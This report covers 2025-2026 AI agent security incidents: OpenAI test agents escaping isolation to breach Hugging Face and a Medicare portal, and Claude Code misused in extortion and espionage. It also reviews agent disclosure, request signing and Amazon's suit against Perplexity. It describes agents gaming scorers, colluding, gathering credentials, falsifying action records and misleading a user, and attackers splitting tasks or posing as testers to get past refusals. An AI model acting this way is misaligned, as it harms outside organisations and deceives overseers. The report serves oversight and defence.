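In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its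 customers' data.

Some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198.

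The incident happened during an evaluation and gives no estimate of how often a customer's coding agent would attack an outside company. The agents' task was to break into software, though not Hugging Face's, and OpenAI had left out the standing instructions, classifiers and reviewing agent that protect its products. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. The incident does show that a large group of capable agents could defeat isolation that OpenAI had tested and trusted.

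OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions to the same kind of test could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But if the original rate were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 20 such agents in a run of 20,000, and one agent's success could help all the others if they could communicate.

The incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on Australian healthcare spending when a government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that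 OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI said the access happened during an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The evaluation setting limits this case in the same way, but the agent's task was much closer to ordinary use. Nobody had asked it to break into anything, and many people ask browser agents to look up statistics. Outsiders don't know which safeguards were on, so they can't tell whether the released product would have done the same.

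The delay in notifying the government drew as much criticism as the access. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and emailed a public mailbox at the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access occurred. The government had not noticed the access on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. Australia also set up a taskforce on how to respond to incidents involving AI.

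### Overeager action or a goal of the model's own

Unlike an overeager agent, a model with a goal of its own would overstep even when this didn't help with the user's task, and it would have a reason to hide its actions. Training an overeager model to stop and ask may well solve the problem, but a model with its own goal could respond to that training by behaving well only when it expects someone to be watching.

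The actions in the GPT-5.6 card are mostly consistent with overeagerness, since Sol deleted machines and moved credentials to do a job the user had requested. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and it has seen none from Sol. The long-running model was also open about evading the scanner, which is evidence against a hidden goal. The false claim about the equation is more worrying because it misled the user, though it too served to make the task look finished.

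The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many did so by cheating, known as reward hacking. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, so cheating did not serve its purpose. But the goal of passing came from the test the agents had been given, which makes it a distorted version of the assigned goal rather than an independent one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but continued because they wrongly assumed it would also check how they had found it.

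Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, drew a similar conclusion from his company's investigation. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

"Overeager" doesn't describe part of the agents' behaviour well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group, while others deliberately risked failing their tasks to produce information for the rest. No user had given them the goal of helping the group. They seem to have picked it up from other agents' messages during the test, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that the model had this goal beforehand. A few agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part.

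The investigators could read much of the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which is far better evidence than the confessions Lemkin and Crane obtained afterwards. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their findings make overeagerness and reward hacking the best explanation so far, but the investigators can't rule out rarer motives in the material nobody read closely.

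### The pauses and what followed

OpenAI paused some of its work three times in 2026 after agents got around restrictions.

| What OpenAI paused | Cause | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model, some weeks before 20 July | The model evaded restrictions during internal use | A monitor for whole runs, new tests and further training |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, in August | The Hugging Face incident | Stronger isolation, more monitoring and more staff for safety and security |
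| Training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Offline environments, and tests in which OpenAI's own agents tried to escape |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the second pause on 18 August. Eight days later, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that some other work was slowly resuming. The company now required monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it used tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI was also changing its training to reward models for stopping or asking when a task is impossible, the situation that had led so many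 agents to cheat.

These remedies fit the known causes, but OpenAI's evidence for them relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but during the investigation it had improved the monitor's ability to detect the behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on that incident and will probably do less well on the next one. Detection also helps only if people act on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious this was.

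In the first outside investigation, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, mostly over one week in July. They did not assess the remedies. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. In September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing and made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit.

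The date limit excluded other incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes in training. According to The Decoder, the investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would directly test OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour comes from persistence, but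 it would be expensive and require access that companies seldom give outsiders.

OpenAI's results for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that a more capable model does not have to take more unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work, including making unauthorised transactions and trying to get around controls. If that holds in ordinary use, training can reverse the increase seen in GPT-5.6. But the comparison comes from OpenAI's own tests, and Blumenthal cites reports that Astra is more prone to deception.

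OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the findings that agents used flaws to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it then addressed those flaws. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route that a persistent agent could find, and the long-running model had needed only about an hour to get around its sandbox.

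METR and Redwood had published less reassuring findings the day before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups' pilot review, done earlier in the year, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

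## Claude Code in extortion and espionage campaigns

In the campaigns that Anthropic began to report in August 2025, people deliberately used Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks and steal their data, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face or an Australian government portal. Training an agent to do only what its user wants does not prevent attacks that the user intends.

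### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and published the report on 13 November.

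The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, which made it hard for Claude to recognise the attack, as it would be for a check that examines one action at a time. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences.

People chose the targets. The agent surveyed a target's systems and looked for weaknesses, but a person had to approve the break-in. People decided whether to use stolen credentials to go further into the network, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the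 results.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. Requests reached several per second at the peak, which is good evidence that software was sending them, since nobody types that fast. It is weaker evidence for the agent's share of the work, because scanning one more server contributes much less than deciding which ministry to attack. Anthropic doesn't say what unit it used to measure the work. If the unit is time, the human share in its two examples could be well under 10%.

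The 80–90% estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the program and to count only the agent's share of running an attack. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the program the hardest part of the system and said that people did it.

Claude also slowed the attackers down, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so they had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it doesn't say how many false claims Claude made or how much time the attackers lost to them.

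### The August 2025 extortion case

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

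| | Extortion case (GTG-2002) | Espionage case (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal who wanted money | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
| Extent | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | About 30 organisations targeted and a handful breached |
| What the agent did | Helped break in, stole and sorted data, set ransom amounts | Surveyed targets, broke in, stole and sorted data |
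| What people did | Directed the intrusions | Built the program, chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Anthropic's response | Bans, work on a new classifier, technical details shared with partners | Bans, improved classifiers, notices to victims and authorities |

Anthropic described the extortion case differently once it had a more automated case to compare it with. In August it wrote that Claude Code had made tactical and strategic decisions. In November it wrote that people had still been very much "in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions can be true, but "autonomous" evidently has no fixed meaning in these reports.

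### Doubts about the espionage report

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the GTG-1002 report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as an attacker's network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That would help those partners protect themselves, but the public cannot use privately shared indicators to check the account.

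The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one from October 2025, in which the security firm Volexity did publish technical evidence about a different group that it believed was using language models. The Stack also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest too. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and has little bearing on whether the attacks happened. In publishing the report, Anthropic also admitted that its own product had helped break into government agencies.

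Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but objected that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. Anthropic itself reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Software has been able to scan thousands of addresses quickly for decades without a language model. Anthropic published the least detail about the part that would be new, which is deciding what to do with the results.

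The dispute over whether the campaign was "autonomous" is partly about wording. Anthropic called it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but its own diagram shows people checking the agent's work at four or more points, by CyberScoop's count. Klein made a more modest and more plausible claim than the report's when he told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

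Some critics also pointed to the low success rate. The newsletter *The Batch* argues in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut the claim of a dangerous new capability. If "a few" means five, the rate was about 17%. It's hard to call that low without knowing how often human teams succeed against similar targets, and a spy agency might consider five successes a very good result.

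Anthropic has not published most of its evidence for the attribution to China. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off, but said he couldn't disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. The hackers may instead have thought Claude Code was the best tool available.

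Only Anthropic has the conversations and account records, and it named no victims whose records could be compared with them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but this is not independent confirmation, because all three researchers work for Anthropic and used its data and scoring system. It is credible that the campaign took place, but the Chinese link and the 80–90% share are Anthropic's estimates, which nobody else has been able to test.

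### What an agent changes for an attacker

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't represent typical misuse.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | Result | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it |
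| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Several large data thefts, including data on about 200 customers of one software company | Did nearly all the work in that operation |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted and at least three breached | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month |
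| A lone French-speaking activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Helped build attack tools and a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement |

The clearest change is that attacks need fewer people. One activist reached 14 organisations and built a searchable database from tens of millions of stolen records, which would normally take several people. Attacks can also be faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning could learn of such an attack after the data had been stolen.

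AI's effect on the skill attackers need is less clear. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, which CyberScoop (2026) reported as AI removing state-sponsored hackers' skill advantage. But the two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. These cases look more like fairly capable people doing the work of a team than novices becoming experts. The skill required may still be falling, because free programs now do much of what GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves.

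In the cases Anthropic described, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. The attacks mostly began in familiar ways, with stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched equipment, so precautions against these still help, although defenders have less time to react when one fails. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step of several of the worst breaches.

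Most attackers don't yet use agents the way GTG-1002 did. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the users used the model to help develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may over-represent more active attackers.

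### Installed agents turned against their owners

In July and August 2025, attackers tried to use agents that developers had already installed. In this kind of attack, malicious software on the developer's computer starts the agent and gives it a task as if it were the user. Training an agent to distrust text in web pages, a defense against prompt injection, doesn't help here because the instruction arrives where the agent expects its user's request.

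The first incident involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces it to an access token with broader permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's build process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the planted code was meant to call the Amazon Q agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the code was meant to make the agent delete users' files and cloud resources.

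AWS had already distributed the code to users, but the attacker had made a syntax error that stopped it from working. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. It replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one.

The second incident did real harm. It involved Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software that has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). Attackers exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation and stole the token that Nx's team used to publish new versions. Socket, a security company, says the team had already fixed the flaw in the main branch of the code, but older branches still contained it. On 26 August the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which were available for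 about four hours.

The attack publicly leaked passwords, tokens or other secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. The attackers then used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. The malware also started any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agent it found, with permission prompts switched off, and told the agent to search for valuable files.

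The agents added little to the theft. About half the victims had one installed, and many of those agents weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because, by default, it could only search the project folder. This restriction helped even though the attacker had started the agent. The AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The files it leaked contained fewer than 100 valid secrets in Wiz's sample, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, mostly through ordinary malware. A later attack with better prompts could steal more this way.

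GitHub removed the public repositories that held the stolen data, but nearly 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. GitHub had cancelled most of them by 30 August. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) reports that the Nx team now requires a person to approve every release and has moved to a publishing method that doesn't use a stored token. Like Railway's changes after the PocketOS deletion, these remedies limit what a credential can do but don't change the agent.

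### Bans, classifiers and shared data

Anthropic usually starts by banning the attacker's accounts, but by then the attacker may already have the data, as in GTG-1002. A banned attacker can also open another account or use someone else's. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to Anthropic's service, so his requests would have appeared to come from the keys' owners. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole such a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

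Classifiers can act earlier, by blocking requests as they come in. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models had classifiers that blocked clearly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development. Anthropic was also developing ways to detect a whole automated attack rather than a single suspicious request. In the GTG-1002 campaign, only their sustained activity had revealed the attackers. Guru and colleagues give no error rates for these systems, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the systems miss.

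Sharing threat data helps defenders even if the attacker has stopped using Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic published network addresses and web domains for several of its cases, which it had not done for GTG-1002. Microsoft had reported on the Russian group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July, so part of that case has support from outside Anthropic.

### Restricted access and its cost to security testers

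Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers need many of the same abilities as attackers, so a model that refused all help with break-ins would be useless to many of the people who prevent them. This makes restriction harder in cybersecurity than in biology, where OpenAI responded to its "High" designation by having the model refuse all help with weapons.

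Anthropic therefore divides cyber requests into two groups. Its most capable models block some work, such as mass data theft, for everyone. Guru and colleagues explain that for work both attackers and defenders do, users go through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue. Separately, Anthropic uses Project Glasswing to study the offensive abilities of its strongest model before releasing it more widely.

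Verification makes the decision depend less on the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a tester. GTG-1002's operators made that claim successfully. Wiz found that a similar claim in the Nx attack made the models refuse more often, which helps when the claim is false but inconveniences real testers who describe their work truthfully.

Even an accurate classifier would block more testers than attackers if testers are much more numerous. Suppose 1,000 testers and ten attackers ask for similar help, and a classifier blocks 90% of the attackers and 5% of the testers. It would stop nine attackers and 50 testers. A large security firm can apply for approval and wait, but the burden is probably heavier for students, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic has not published how many testers it blocks or turns away,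 so the size of this burden is not publicly known.

Verified people can also be dangerous. One of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. The student with the security internship might also have passed a background check. Anthropic would need to keep monitoring people after approving them, which testers who handle clients' secrets may dislike.

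The restrictions have given criminals a reason to steal access. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He stole customers' API keys from one AI company and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, but all of them failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period it studied. That is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some activity.

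The restrictions seem justified for the strongest features, because a delay of a few days harms most testers less than an automated break-in harms its victims. The case is weaker for abilities that attackers can already get from freely available models, since restricting those mainly slows down people who follow the rules.

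## What developers disclose and how agents identify themselves to websites

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their agents' safety than most developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, hosted at MIT, covers 30 agents and reports that only four have a system card for the agent itself rather than for its underlying model. Website owners often have even less information, because many agents' requests look like those of a person using an ordinary browser.

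### How the Index chose and recorded agents

The researchers started with 95 candidates, found with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, which included making at least three tool calls by itself. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, and be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. Thirty agents qualified as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 13 platforms for automating business work and five browser agents. The Index includes Claude Code, which can do general work by writing code, but not tools that only help with programming, such as GitHub Copilot.

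For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, such as which actions need the user's approval and how the agent identifies itself to websites. A second researcher checked every entry. Of the 240 fields about safety (eight per agent), 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
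| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Outside testing | 3, with no information for 23 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere the paper counts only two, ChatGPT agent and the Gemini model, so the total seems to depend on what counts as an agent's own card. The figures for outside testing don't account for four agents. ChatGPT agent is probably one of them, because its entry lists an outside tester but the paper doesn't include it among the three agents it names as having been tested.

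Four agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, act on their own with no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all agents at once, which may discourage them from stopping a single faulty one. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so they did not establish whether the documented stop buttons work in time.

An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information. Some of the 25 products with no published safety results may have been tested thoroughly in private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments, so most of the gaps are unconfirmed. Customers still can't tell an agent that its developer tested privately from one that nobody tested.

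Half of the agents' entries refer to a general safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but such a policy doesn't describe how a particular agent behaved. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds on Claude can cite Anthropic's tests of the model, but those tests don't cover the tools and permissions that the company adds.

In the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different criteria, so comparing the two doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

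### The entry for ChatGPT agent

The AI Agent Index's online entry *ChatGPT Agent* uses public documents to describe one of the better-documented products. It places the agent at levels 2 to 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user directs everything at level 1 and only observes at level 5. The agent spans several levels because the user can take over the browser, the agent can ask for guidance, and in some cases the agent goes ahead if the user doesn't answer.

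The entry also records the approval step for purchases, the remote browser and the user's ability to stop the agent at any time. It lists the risks OpenAI tested for, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, but gives no success rates for prompt injection. A reader would have to look those up in OpenAI's system card.

The entry also names only SecureBio as an outside tester, although OpenAI's system card, which the entry cites, describes work by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI too. It lists access to stored memories in one field but records in another that OpenAI had switched memory off at launch. It gives compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". The Index is therefore good for finding the documents, but its blanks and counts need checking against them.

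One field sets ChatGPT agent apart from the other 29 agents. It was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests to websites.

### How a signed request works

A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. Any program can send any string, so the string is weak evidence of what is visiting. When Willison captured a request from ChatGPT agent in August 2025, the string identified it as Chrome. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only seven of its 30 agents publish stable strings and network addresses that site owners can check, while six explicitly use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses.

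An agent that runs in the user's own browser is especially hard to recognise. Its requests come from the user's network address and carry the user's login cookies, so the website treats the agent as the user unless the developer adds something to identify it.

ChatGPT agent adds a digital signature, which relies on a pair of keys. OpenAI keeps the private key secret and uses it to create signatures. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The process has five steps:

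1. **Publish the public key.** OpenAI puts it in a directory on chatgpt.com, whose address appears in Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*.
2. **Select what to sign.** In Willison's example, this was the website's host name, the method (such as fetching or submitting data), the path of the page and a header naming chatgpt.com. The signature also covers its own creation time, an expiry time one hour later and a nonce, a random value meant to be used once.
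3. **Sign the request.** OpenAI's software computes a signature from these parts with the private key and attaches it to the request, along with a list of what it signed.
4. **Check the signature.** The website's software fetches the public key and tests whether the signature matches the parts it received. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. **Decide what to do.** The site owner can allow the agent, restrict it to certain pages or block it.

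SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, explains that the check protects it against forged, altered and repeated requests. Someone who copies the chatgpt.com header but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature. Someone who copies a whole request and sends it to a different website also fails, because the host name no longer matches. If they send it to the same site again within the hour, the signature still matches, so the site must record the nonces it has already accepted.

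The signature proves that a request is unaltered only in the parts it covers. In Willison's example, it did not cover the user's cookies or anything after a question mark in the page's address, where search terms often appear. Ordinary web encryption still protects those parts on their way to the site.

A valid signature also can't show that the user wanted the action. If a planted instruction led the agent to order the wrong tickets, OpenAI's software would still sign the request. The user's login identifies the account, but the site can't tell whether the account's owner approved the purchase unless it asks them separately, for example by sending a code to their phone.

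The signature also doesn't distinguish an honest customer from someone using the same agent to buy up tickets for resale. In the IETF's draft standard for signing bots' requests, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the "user" behind an agent may be another computer system, so a signature doesn't establish that any person is involved. (The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards.)

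Signing suits a browser that runs on the developer's servers, where the private key can stay secret. If a developer put the same key in every copy of a browser that runs on users' computers, someone could extract it and use it to sign requests from any program. The developer could avoid this by having its servers sign each request or by issuing separate keys, but either would take more work.

The other obstacle is commercial, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block if a site's owner wants to keep agents out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a guide to a current product that signs its requests in this way, asks site owners to let signed requests through so that their security software doesn't block them by mistake. This works well when the owner welcomes agents.

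### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon then tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

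Amazon argued that a customer's permission isn't enough, because the customer doesn't own the store's computers. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a helpful precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in that case that a website can revoke another company's access even if users gave that company their passwords. Amazon also argued that Perplexity was itself involved, because its servers directed the assistant inside password-protected pages.

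Perplexity answered that the assistant acted only on the user's instructions and that Perplexity's computers never connected to Amazon's. On this view, a customer who is allowed to use the checkout page may also choose software to use it for them. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

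Both companies had money at stake, but their disagreement doesn't depend on it. If a website's objection always prevailed, a shop could ban a tool just for helping customers find lower prices elsewhere. But the shop also couldn't exclude an agent with known security flaws if the user's permission were always enough, and researchers had found several such flaws in Comet. A reasonable rule would probably depend on why the site objects, and anti-hacking laws aren't a good basis for judging that.

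Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, though she found the question close. This was a temporary order to bar Perplexity's shopping assistant from protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

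On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning, which is based on how data travels. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably did not break either law. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had directly caused the messages to be sent.

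The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

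The ruling holds only that, under these two laws and on the facts so far, Perplexity was not the one accessing the site. It does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's objection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, the court leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. The decision was meant partly to protect customers, but it may leave them easier to pursue than Perplexity.

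The August ruling's reasoning also depends heavily on how a company builds its agent. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. ChatGPT agent's browser runs on OpenAI's servers, which do contact the website, so the ruling may not protect it. Yet running the browser remotely keeps the agent off the user's computer and makes its requests easier to sign. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to prefer running agents on users' computers, where websites have more difficulty identifying them.

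### The position in late 2026

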